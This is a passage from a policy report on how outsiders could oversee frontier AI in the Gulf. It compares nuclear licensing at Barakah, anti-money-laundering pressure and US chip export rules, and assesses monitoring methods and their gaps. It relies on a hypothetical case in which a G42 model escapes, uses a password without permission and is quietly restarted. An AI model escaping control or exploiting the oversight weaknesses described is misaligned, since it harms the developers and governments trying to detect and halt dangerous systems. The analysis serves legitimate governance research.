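But FANR did not automatically license the operator, Nawah, and Viktorsson spoke about the process more openly than most Emirati officials speak about a flagship project. He said publicly that the reactor was almost technically ready, but that FANR could not yet license Nawah and he couldn't say when it would (TahawulTech). When FANR opened a new emergency centre, he said again that it was not ready to issue the licence (World Nuclear News' *FANR in final stages of Barakah licensing process*).

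The evidence would be stronger if Nawah had declared itself ready, the ruler had wanted the electricity and FANR had still refused. No public document shows this happening. Perhaps Nawah never tried because it expected a refusal, which is how good regulators usually secure compliance, or perhaps nobody powerful was in a hurry.

Either way, the 23 months that the reactor stood finished but unlicensed cost very roughly $580 million, although some of that time would have gone on testing anyway. A 1,400 MW reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time produces about 11 terawatt-hours a year. Buying the gas to produce the same electricity in an efficient power station would cost around $300 million a year, if gas costs $4 per million British thermal units. Abu Dhabi has therefore already accepted a loss for the sake of safety of about the same size as the $500 million that the test case assumed for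 a long halt.

The danger was much closer to home, though. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at about $190 billion. Suppose that starting Barakah with unready staff raised the chance of a similar accident by one percentage point, and that the ruler would bear half of the damage, as in the earlier example of a purely domestic disaster. His expected loss is

0.5 × 0.01 × $190 billion = $0.95 billion,

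which is more than the cost of waiting. He would wait even if nobody abroad were watching.

Some elected governments have done worse than the UAE at keeping nuclear regulators independent. Before Fukushima, Japan's regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 an inquiry set up by the Japanese parliament blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. The law governing FANR, the UAE's regulator, was stricter from the start. But it is hard to see who in Abu Dhabi would hold such an inquiry or publish its findings.

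### Reviewers by invitation, inspectors by right

The IAEA, an intergovernmental agency in Vienna, has two jobs at Barakah but a right to enter for only one of them. For the other, reviewing safety, it sends teams of experts when the government invites them. Seventeen experts came in December 2011. They were impressed by how quickly the UAE had built its regulator, FANR, partly by merging five existing bodies, but wanted a policy on radioactive waste and clearer roles in an emergency. A follow-up team in 2015 found that the UAE had dealt with 43 of the 48 earlier findings. In 2018 another team made ten recommendations and seven suggestions and listed seven good practices, including FANR's requirement that the operator submit a readiness report (World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes UAE nuclear infrastructure review*). According to the IAEA, the UAE's ambassador said the country had hosted ten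 major review missions by then.

Outsiders can read the 2018 report, and FANR promised to publish the 2011 and 2015 reports. For a later review of how Nawah runs the plant, the IAEA let managers correct factual errors in a draft and planned to send the final version to the government (World Nuclear News' *IAEA finds operational safety enhanced at UAE plant*).

The IAEA describes its regulatory missions as "peer reviews, not inspections or audits". The UAE could have stopped inviting them after the first critical report, and it deserves credit for continuing.

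The other job is to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to a weapon, and the UAE has accepted binding duties to allow this. IAEA inspectors verify the country's nuclear material under its safeguards agreement. The UAE has also adopted the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit sites with no declared material, arrive at short notice and take environmental samples. The IAEA has concluded for three years running that all nuclear material in the UAE is in peaceful use, according to Dubai Eye 103.8's *UAE nuclear facilities used for "peaceful purposes," report concludes*.

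Foreign governments were content with access by invitation for reactor safety, because an accident would hurt Emiratis first. They insisted on a legal right of access to guard against a bomb, which would threaten other countries. An escaped AI model is more like the bomb, because it could also harm people in other countries.

In May 2026 a drone strike set fire to a generator outside the plant's inner perimeter, and the third reactor lost its external power supply. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the attack a serious compromise of nuclear safety (Gulf Times' *UAE nuclear plant attack 'serious compromise of nuclear safety'* (2026)). In October an IAEA mission said the response had been effective (World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026)). The episode is good evidence of emergency planning but weaker evidence of candour, because an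 attacker had caused the damage, as with Amazon's data centres, and the state had little reason to hide it.

### What Washington asked of each country

The UAE accepted these duties partly because it wanted foreign technology. American law requires a cooperation agreement, known as a 123 agreement, before large nuclear exports. Any partner without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material and get American consent before it enriches or reprocesses what it receives. If it breaks its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand the exports back.

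The UAE went further in 2009. It gave up uranium enrichment and plutonium reprocessing, the two processes that can produce material for a bomb, and promised to adopt the Additional Protocol. Specialists call this combination the "gold standard", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*. The FANR law also bans both processes. The UAE therefore has to buy its enriched fuel abroad, and reactors like those at Barakah need a fresh batch roughly every 18 months. If its suppliers stopped selling, Barakah would eventually have to shut down, a penalty the ruler couldn't cancel by decree.

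Saudi Arabia has accepted much less. It has had a safeguards agreement since 2009, but for years it also had a small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspection procedures in countries with very little nuclear material. The kingdom kept this arrangement, despite repeated IAEA requests to update it, while an Argentinian company built a research reactor there. In September 2023 the energy minister promised a change, and the kingdom gave up the protocol in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. It has still not adopted the Additional Protocol. KEYT reported that the Saudis long worried the Additional Protocol could, in theory, let inspectors into a holy city.

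The kingdom also has a nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Radiological Regulatory Commission, set up in 2018. But the country has no power reactors yet, and its research reactor has no fuel. Nobody knows how the commission would behave if it had to hold up a project that the crown prince wanted finished.

In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a civil nuclear cooperation agreement, known as a 123 agreement, after more than a decade of talks. According to an analysis by the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that wants stricter terms, the agreement doesn't require the Additional Protocol. It also lets the two governments agree to uranium enrichment in the kingdom after a two-year joint study, at first up to 5 per cent and possibly up to 20 per cent later. A separate safeguards agreement gives IAEA inspectors access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if already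 on site, but only at places where the two countries work together. Two side letters remain secret.

President Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August. It takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress blocks or changes it, and long recesses can pause the count. The day after he announced the deal, Trump said it depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords and so recognising Israel, but the text contains no such condition. In late November it was unclear whether the agreement was in force.

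Supporters of the deal argue that Russia or China would otherwise build the Saudi programme with fewer safeguards. The Arms Control Association replies that the guidelines of the main supplier countries, including Russia and China, also call for the Additional Protocol before any sale of enrichment technology. It adds that neither country has sold such technology to Riyadh. But the guidelines are not binding, so neither side can be sure what Russia or China would do.

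American companies also stand to gain from the agreement, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) calls a "multi-billion-dollar partnership". A government that wants to sell something is poorly placed to insist on strict terms, and Riyadh got looser ones by waiting. Those looser terms may also affect the UAE. Its 2009 agreement came with a promise that Washington would not give any other country in the Middle East better terms, and the UAE can ask to renegotiate if it does.

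Even so, the weaker Saudi arrangement would give nuclear inspectors more access than any outside inspector has to AI. No foreign inspector has the right to enter one of Humain's data centres at 24 hours' notice and check what is running there.

### The grey list

The UAE's record on money laundering looks worse than its record at the Barakah nuclear plant, but controlling money laundering is more like overseeing frontier AI. When a corrupt official hides stolen money by buying a Dubai flat, most of the victims live abroad, while Dubai's banks, estate agents and gold traders earn fees. The ruler therefore bears little of the harm, and most of the pressure to act has to come from outside the country.

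Most of it came from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris. The FATF writes the international standards against money laundering and sends experts to check whether countries follow them. It puts countries with serious gaps on a public "grey list" until they complete an agreed plan. The listing carries no sanctions, but foreign banks usually check customers from these countries more carefully, which makes business slower and more expensive.

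In April 2020 the FATF reported that the UAE needed "fundamental and major improvements". The evaluators were especially worried by how few money-laundering cases prosecutors had brought in Dubai, given the size of its financial sector. The government had time to avoid the FATF's grey list, and in 2021 it created a central office to coordinate the work. A committee under the foreign minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed, another of the president's brothers, oversaw the office. But the FATF was not satisfied and grey-listed the UAE in March 2022.

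The UAE then began raising the numbers the FATF counted, such as investigations, prosecutions, requests to foreign police and reports of suspicious payments. The government said its regulators had imposed 249 million dirhams (about $68 million) in fines in 2023 by that autumn, compared with 76 million in all of 2022. The FATF removed the UAE from the list on 23 February 2024, after just under two years. South Africa, which has independent courts and a free press, took about eight months longer to get off the list. Rule by decree seems to have helped the UAE, since one committee could give orders to every ministry involved.

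Critics thought the FATF had moved too early. In April 2024 the European Parliament voted against removing the UAE from the EU's own list of high-risk countries. A month later *Dubai Unlocked*, a journalistic investigation based on leaked property records, identified alleged criminals and people under sanctions among the owners of Dubai property. The Swiss aid group Swissaid estimated that traders had brought more than 400 tonnes of undeclared African gold into the UAE in 2022. This evidence suggests that a country can meet targets for fines and investigations while a lot of dirty money keeps arriving, because enforcement is much easier to count than its effects. It does not prove that the UAE missed its targets.

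It is also hard to tell whom the UAE punished, because the central bank often announces a fine without naming the company. It fined 11 unnamed banks in January 2021, and in May 2025 it fined an unnamed currency-exchange company 200 million dirhams, its largest known penalty of this kind. Outsiders can't check whether any state-controlled bank has paid a fine. The same secrecy would make a fine on G42 much weaker evidence of credible oversight.

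But enforcement continued after the UAE left the FATF's grey list. In the summer of 2024 the economy ministry suspended 32 gold refineries for three months, and in 2025 the government issued a new law against money laundering. Officials had a good reason to continue because the FATF's next full evaluation was due to begin in 2026. Repeated evaluations make it harder for a country to reform only long enough to pass one.

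Surprisingly, grey-listing did not obviously reduce the flow of money into the UAE. Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated in an International Monetary Fund study that it cuts the money flowing into a country by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. But foreign direct investment in the UAE rose from about $21 billion in 2021 to $31 billion in 2023, according to United Nations figures, although it might have risen faster without the listing. The rulers still worked hard to get off the list, probably because they cared about Dubai's reputation as a financial centre. The list was public, so in the terms of the halt decision, q was close to 1 and a modest S was enough.

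The outside bodies judging the UAE's controls also had other interests. In June 2025, a few weeks after the EU and the UAE opened trade negotiations, the European Commission again proposed taking the UAE off the EU's list of countries at high risk of money laundering. This time Parliament let the change through.

### Which of these conditions frontier AI has

Outside standards worked at Barakah, and partly worked on money laundering, under conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks.

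| Condition | Barakah | Money laundering | Frontier AI in the Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed standards that most governments accept | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outsiders with access | By right for nuclear material, by invitation for safety | Evaluators every few years | No right of access |
| Something valuable that outsiders can withhold | Fuel, parts and American consent | Easy dealings with foreign banks | Advanced chips, at present |
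| Harm that falls mainly on the ruler's own country | Yes, from a reactor accident | No | Only partly |
| Delay that costs money but loses no race | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Experienced regulators to hire | Many | Many | Few |

Frontier AI most resembles nuclear safety and money-laundering controls in the leverage that outsiders have. A few foreign suppliers control chips, just as a few control reactor fuel, but fuel runs out, while chips keep working for years after delivery.

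The lack of standards is a basic problem. FANR could compare Barakah with a similar reactor already running in South Korea and with IAEA standards that engineers had revised over decades. A frontier model is by definition among the first of its kind. An inspector at G42 could establish that the model had used the password, but there is no agreed test for whether resuming training is safe. An experienced foreign chief like Travers would also be hard to find, since the few people who understand these systems mostly work for the companies that build them.

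Competition may be the largest difference between nuclear power and frontier AI. Barakah started in 2020 instead of 2017, so Abu Dhabi burned more gas, but the reactor was just as useful when it opened. An AI model released three years late is worth almost nothing. Even a three-month delay could let a rival win the customers, so a ruler who accepted delays to a reactor might not accept them for a model.

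A monarchy could supply some of the missing conditions itself. Emirati ministers could adapt the FANR law for large data centres and invite foreign experts to review how it works. They did not need permission to do this for reactors. But the UAE gave up enrichment and opened undeclared sites to inspectors as part of a bargain with other governments. Those governments already had an inspection agency with 50 years of experience, and even that agency got its strongest access rights only in 1997, after inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme.

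## What the United States and foreign companies can check or withhold

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia depend on American-designed chips, and the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who may buy them. BIS can set conditions on a sale or refuse the next one. Foreign inspectors have no right to enter the two countries' AI data centres, but American companies run some of the sites, so their staff can see and stop things that foreign governments can't.

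### What the July 2026 rule allows

The rule that exempted G42 and Core42 from chip licensing, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on 10 July 2026. BIS moved the UAE out of two groups of countries that face tighter controls because of chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and missiles (D:4), and into group A:5, alongside close American allies. Approved Emirati buyers can now get many military and industrial goods without a separate licence for each sale.

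BIS treats advanced AI chips more strictly. An exporter still needs a licence to send them to the UAE unless the final recipient and all the end users are on an approved list. The list covers:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies;
- G42 and Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The rule sets no limit on how many chips these buyers can order. BIS also says it intends to look favourably on licence applications from MGX.

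Under the binding text of the rule, the approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The rule gives 6 April both times it mentions the date, though some law firms give 10 April. The introduction to the rule says that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their status. The binding text doesn't include that condition. Read literally, it would allow BIS to extend the approval even if G42 remained Emirati, or let it lapse even if G42 became American.

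Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause and didn't know how G42 could satisfy it. Satisfying it might mean registering in an American state, selling a majority of the shares, or putting sensitive parts of the business under a separate American-controlled board. In July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. By September, according to Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026), G42 was in early talks about either an American majority shareholder or a new entity in the United States, but had not decided anything.

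A sale to American owners would change the test case, because they could appoint directors with no ties to the ruler, and those directors could demand the training logs. Registering the company in Delaware under the same owners would change very little.

But G42 has a commercial reason to stay Emirati. It sells "sovereign AI", which lets other governments use its machines without coming under American law. American police with a warrant can demand data from an American company wherever the company stores it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" G42's offer. June Park, a political economist EnterpriseAM interviewed, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its present status without restructuring G42.

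### Humain's licence

Humain has no standing approval. When the Commerce Department approved the 35,000-chip purchases by Humain and G42 in November 2025, it said the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but didn't publish those requirements. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI thaw*, the American president and the Saudi crown prince signed a memorandum the same month that gave the kingdom access to advanced American AI and imposed some safeguards.

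Washington can revoke Humain's licence for a particular product or user, and Park warned that the Saudi permission "may be ephemeral". BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but Park said it wasn't clear whether Humain had a similar arrangement. BIS therefore probably knows less about what happens to Humain's chips than to G42's, but it can refuse Humain's next order more easily than it can refuse one from G42 before April.

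### Conditions written with China in mind

BIS has written its conditions mainly to keep American computing power away from China. Its latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts who can use chips remotely as well as where the chips are. BIS used to advise cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export. Now a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance".

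That unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. At the precision developers commonly use for training, one of Humain's B300 chips scores 2,250 × 16 = 36,000, so the threshold is about

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 chips,

or fewer at the lower precision where the chip is fastest. Humain's first delivery of 6,000 is 18 times larger.

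The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre later takes on a Chinese customer above the threshold, it needs permission even for chips it has already installed, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, and a data centre that won't share this information gives exporters a reason to stop the sale. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers who train models for Chinese companies. Humain will therefore have to find out who rents its machines and whom those customers work for, which is more than either Gulf government clearly requires.

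None of these checks would reveal the escape in the test case. G42 could prove that no Chinese company had used its machines, that no chip had left the building and that no unauthorized person had entered it, and still restart the model the next morning. Neither rule requires a developer to test a model, report an incident to BIS or stop a run. Good security helps a little, because a company that records who used which machine will have better logs after an incident.

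The November rule also abolished a scheme for approving data centres in advance, which had required more of operators. According to CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces American trade regulations, an operator needed a credible plan or a good record on security, export compliance and human rights, and could have no ties to military and intelligence users. G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, might have struggled to meet the last condition. But none of the conditions covered dangerous behaviour by a model.

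BIS already requires independent tests of chips sold to China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register makes exporters send the chips to an outside laboratory in the United States, which checks how fast they are. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is much harder, but Washington could make a sale depend on it in the same way.

BIS's authority to go that far is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, and then issued the November rule without it. A cloud company could challenge the rule in court. BIS would face less legal risk if it wrote a safety condition into a particular licence, since G42 or Humain could decline the chips.

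### The private agreements

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which they negotiated in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft says the agreement commits G42 to standards on security, export controls and responsible AI, but neither company has published the text. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could enforce G42's commitments through arbitration in London.

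So G42 has already accepted a contract that a Gulf court can't cancel. The contract's weakness is that Microsoft would have to bring the case against a company it partly owns, in a country where it is building data centres. Smith's seat on the board might be more useful. A director can ask to see an incident report, and he would probably get it if he knew about the incident. In the test case, he would know only if the managers told the board.

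G42 signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and published its own safety framework in February 2025. It promised to test its models for abilities that would help with biological weapons or hacking, and to pause development if it couldn't secure a dangerous model well enough. The promise to pause is closer to a halt rule than anything in the American conditions, but G42's own staff decide when it applies, and nobody outside the company can enforce it. Humain doesn't seem to have published a similar framework.

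The United States and the UAE announced security commitments for Stargate UAE in May 2025. American companies would operate the data centres, and both governments would require checks on who used the computing power and controls to stop chips going elsewhere. Five months later, Mint's *What oil monarchies can bring to the AI table* reported leaked details suggesting that the American government would let only American companies working in the UAE, such as Oracle, have the first chips, while the Emiratis pushed for direct sales.

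The table compares these terms with what the test case needs.

| Terms | Keeping chips from being diverted | Securing the site | Keeping Chinese users out | Testing models, reporting incidents or halting a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 rule for the UAE | Yes | Not in the text | Through other export rules | No |
| November 2026 rule | Yes | Not the main aim | Yes | No |
| Humain's chip licence | Probably | Yes, but the terms are secret | Probably | Nothing public |
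| Microsoft's agreement with G42 | Yes | Yes | Probably | "Responsible AI", with no public detail |
| Stargate UAE commitments | Yes | Yes | Customer checks | Nothing public |

### Who could stop a model at Stargate UAE

OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate Stargate UAE, so people in San Francisco would control an OpenAI model there and could stop it remotely without asking anyone in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, applies to its models wherever they run. The 2025 version requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the highest level of danger.

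This protection depends on who owns the model. If G42 rented part of the same campus and trained its own model there, OpenAI's policy wouldn't apply. Oracle could see how many machines G42 was using and could cut off its service, but cloud companies don't normally read their customers' training logs. Oracle would also be reluctant to cut off G42 because G42 built the site.

The contracts aren't public, but Abu Dhabi's ruler could order OpenAI by decree to keep a service running, and a local court would be unlikely to stop him. He also controls the site's land and electricity and its workers' visas, so he could easily shut it down. Keeping it running against OpenAI's wishes would be harder, because OpenAI could delete its models remotely or cancel the digital keys that unlock them, and Oracle and Nvidia could stop supplying updates and repairs.

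A secret demand for access is more worrying. The ruler might want a copy of the model or of what its users type, and staff in Abu Dhabi could go to prison for refusing. Smith told Reuters in 2024 that Microsoft had considered a "vault within a vault", a separate locked area for the AI chips. Newer chips can also encrypt a model while it runs, so that the building's owner can't read it. But in October 2025 academic researchers defeated several such systems, including Nvidia's, by attaching cheap equipment to the server. This required physical access, which a host government can get.

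Democracies make such demands too. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to give it access to users' encrypted backups. Apple withdrew the encryption feature from Britain and challenged the order before a tribunal. The public learned of the order through a leak to The Washington Post. In Abu Dhabi a company could also withdraw, but it would be less likely to win in court, and local staff who leaked the order would risk much more.

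### How far foreign AI laws reach

California's frontier AI law regulates developers wherever their machines are, so OpenAI would have to publish its safety framework and report critical incidents even if it trained a model entirely in Abu Dhabi. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. That is very little money for OpenAI, and the publicity would hurt the company more.

The law could in principle cover G42 or Humain if they trained a large enough model. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including the revenue of affiliates under the same owner, so Humain's own small sales wouldn't exempt it. But a California prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the state may regulate a foreign company's work abroad, and then collect the fine. The case would be much stronger if the company sold the model in California.

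New York's RAISE Act will cover models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It would not cover a model that never left Abu Dhabi. However, EnterpriseAM reports that Core42 is expanding a data centre at Lake Mariner in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts. If G42 also ran the model from the test case there, the law might apply, and some G42 property would be within the state's jurisdiction.

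A company in Abu Dhabi that sells a general-purpose model in the EU has to follow the EU's AI Act and appoint a representative in the EU. The European Commission considers the main training run the start of a model's lifecycle, so duties to assess and reduce risk can apply while the model is still being trained in Abu Dhabi. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, which might cover the escape. But if G42 trains a model only for the Emirati government and never offers it in Europe, the Commission has no authority over it.

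These laws therefore cover American developers in the Gulf fairly well and, to some extent, Gulf developers who want foreign customers. They barely cover models that a Gulf state builds for its own ministries or security services, and those models may worry outsiders most. Even where the laws apply, the regulator would have to rely on the company's own reports.

### Would Washington use its leverage?

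Washington has withheld chips from the Gulf before. In late 2023 the Biden administration tightened its export rules because it feared that Nvidia's best chips would reach China through Saudi Arabia or the UAE, and flagship projects in both countries stopped or fell behind, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations. The Trump administration was friendlier but still slow to approve exports. In May 2026, a year after the two governments announced their AI deal, Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress said that BIS had approved only a fraction of G42's promised chips and that none had arrived, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* (2026). The pressure also worked on G42, which sold its sensitive Chinese holdings to ease American concerns.

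A company can act before the government does. In November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, on a trade blacklist after investigating for more than two years whether the company had passed chips to China. Nvidia said it had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*.

All of these cases were about China. There is no public case of Washington refusing chips because a developer trained a model unsafely, and G42 seems very unlikely to be the first. The July rule shows why. In it, BIS praises the UAE for playing "a key role" in the war against Iran, and cites its trade with the United States and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment there. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in all, and American forces use its bases. Abu Dhabi also owns shares in three leading American AI companies,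 which would not want a dispute with an investor.

The president's family also has a financial interest. Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi company, bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, in a $500 million deal, EnterpriseAM reports. The Wall Street Journal reported early in 2026 that Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, was behind the buyer and that the parties had signed four days before the president's inauguration. World Liberty and the White House have denied that the deal affected chip policy, and there is no public proof that it did. But a BIS official who wanted to delay a shipment to G42 would know that its chairman had reportedly invested in the president's family business.

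Congress may push the other way. Democratic lawmakers questioned the investment and promised to investigate if they won control. They won both chambers in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). They take over in January, three months before G42's approval expires. They can demand documents and hold hearings on the renewal, but they can't easily force BIS to refuse it, because the president could veto a new law. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that he couldn't see American cooperation with the Gulf reversing completely, since American and Gulf companies now depend on each other.

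President Trump made American policy less predictable on 20 November when he said at the White House, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," and threatened any company that did so with "a tremendous tax". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reported that he had not yet told his own officials and didn't explain how the tax would work or which companies would pay. In the reported remarks, he mentioned a project in Finland but not the Gulf. He would probably need Congress to pass a new tax. Only four months earlier, his administration had made it easier for eight American companies to build in the UAE.

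If Trump carried out his threat in the Gulf, oversight would probably get worse. OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft would have a reason to leave, while G42 and Humain could go on buying chips. If the American companies left, the remaining sites would be those where the fewest people could safely report a danger. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026), published in The National, suggests that uncertainty over American policy could give companies in the region an edge.

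Withholding chips also gives Washington less leverage as more are installed. At the earlier estimate of 2.3 kilowatts per chip, Stargate UAE's first gigawatt will hold about 435,000 chips. When the first 200 megawatts are full, Washington can still refuse to supply the other four-fifths, but once the whole gigawatt is running, it can refuse only replacements and chips for expansion. The installed chips would remain useful for perhaps four to six years.

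The penalty may also be too large to use for a small incident. Washington would be unlikely to stop chip sales to a wartime partner because a model had used a stray password and caused no damage. If a cut-off would cost the ruler $3 billion but he sees only a one in ten chance of it, he would treat it as a $300 million loss when deciding whether to halt. A one-month delay to a single shipment would cost him less, but he would find the threat much easier to believe. BIS could already delay a shipment to Humain in this way.

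### What outsiders could ask to see

Before they could withhold anything over a safety failure, foreigners would have to learn about it. Researchers and officials have proposed several ways to check, and the simplest only show where a chip is. A chip sends a signed message to a trusted server, and the time it takes limits how far away it can be, since a signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Dubai within three milliseconds, the signal had to go there and back, so the chip is at most

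3 ÷ 2 × 200 = 300 km

away and can't be in China. Nvidia has built software that can check location, but customers choose whether to install it.

Other proposals would show what the chips are doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips should occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would check that the record produced the same fingerprints. They wouldn't need to examine every chip. Suppose that Humain has 35,000 chips and uses 6,000 of them for a run that it hasn't declared. If inspectors pick 25 chips at random, the chance that they find at least one from the hidden run is

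1 − (29,000 ÷ 35,000)²⁵ ≈ 0.99.

Large training runs would therefore be hard to hide, as long as inspectors had a complete list of the chips and nobody had tampered with the chips. Today's chips don't keep such fingerprints, so the method is still some way off.

It would also miss most of the test case, in which the run may be legal and fully declared. The fingerprints might show that training stopped one night and restarted the next day, but an inspector would need the engineers' logs to find out why.

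| Method | What it would show | Use in the test case | What the host could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location reports | Whether chips have left the country | None | To install the software |
| Usage records from chips | How much training is going on | Shows that the run stopped and restarted | A full list of chips, or access to them |
| Published audits | Whether the company follows its own rules | Some, if the auditor chooses which incidents to examine | An independent auditor, or publication |
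| Copies of logs stored abroad | What the model did | A lot, if somebody reads them | To send trade secrets out of the country |
| Resident inspectors | What happens on the site every day | A lot, if they can read logs and talk to staff | Visas, entry to certain rooms, private interviews |
| Independent model tests | Whether the model would try to escape again | Helps to decide whether to resume | Access to an unreleased model |

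Published audits are the easiest check for a host to accept, but also the easiest to weaken. If G42 chooses the auditor and decides which incidents he sees, he could write an honest report that omits the escape. An audit would be much more useful if the auditor could pick incidents from the complete log and publish his findings without G42's approval.

A resident inspector would be harder to mislead. She would notice if the night shift stayed late, and an engineer who would never call a foreign newspaper might talk to her in the canteen. But the engineer would need protection from retaliation, and the inspector would need a visa that the government couldn't cancel for asking awkward questions. Diplomatic status would protect her from arrest but not from expulsion, though if she were expelled, foreign governments would at least know that something was wrong.

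Both states would have good reasons to refuse some of this. Foreign inspectors could steal trade secrets or spy for their own governments. War makes the objection stronger. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards put G42 on a list of 18 potential targets in March, and that in October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened governments and companies in the region that help AI firms he accuses of aiding attacks on Iran. Abu Dhabi could reasonably refuse to publish floor plans or details of its power supply. But an attacker would learn almost nothing from a report that a model had used a password without permission, so the risk of attack is a poor reason to keep incident reports secret.

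An Emirati official could also point out that Washington doesn't require resident inspectors at American data centres, and ask why the UAE should accept them first. One answer is that G42 wants something from the United States by April and OpenAI doesn't. The UAE accepted strict nuclear terms for a similar reason, but it may resent accepting strict terms again for AI if its American competitors stay exempt. A fairer offer would apply the same inspection to a G42 site in Abu Dhabi and an American site in Texas. Washington would then have to accept foreign inspectors too, which it might resist as strongly as Abu Dhabi.
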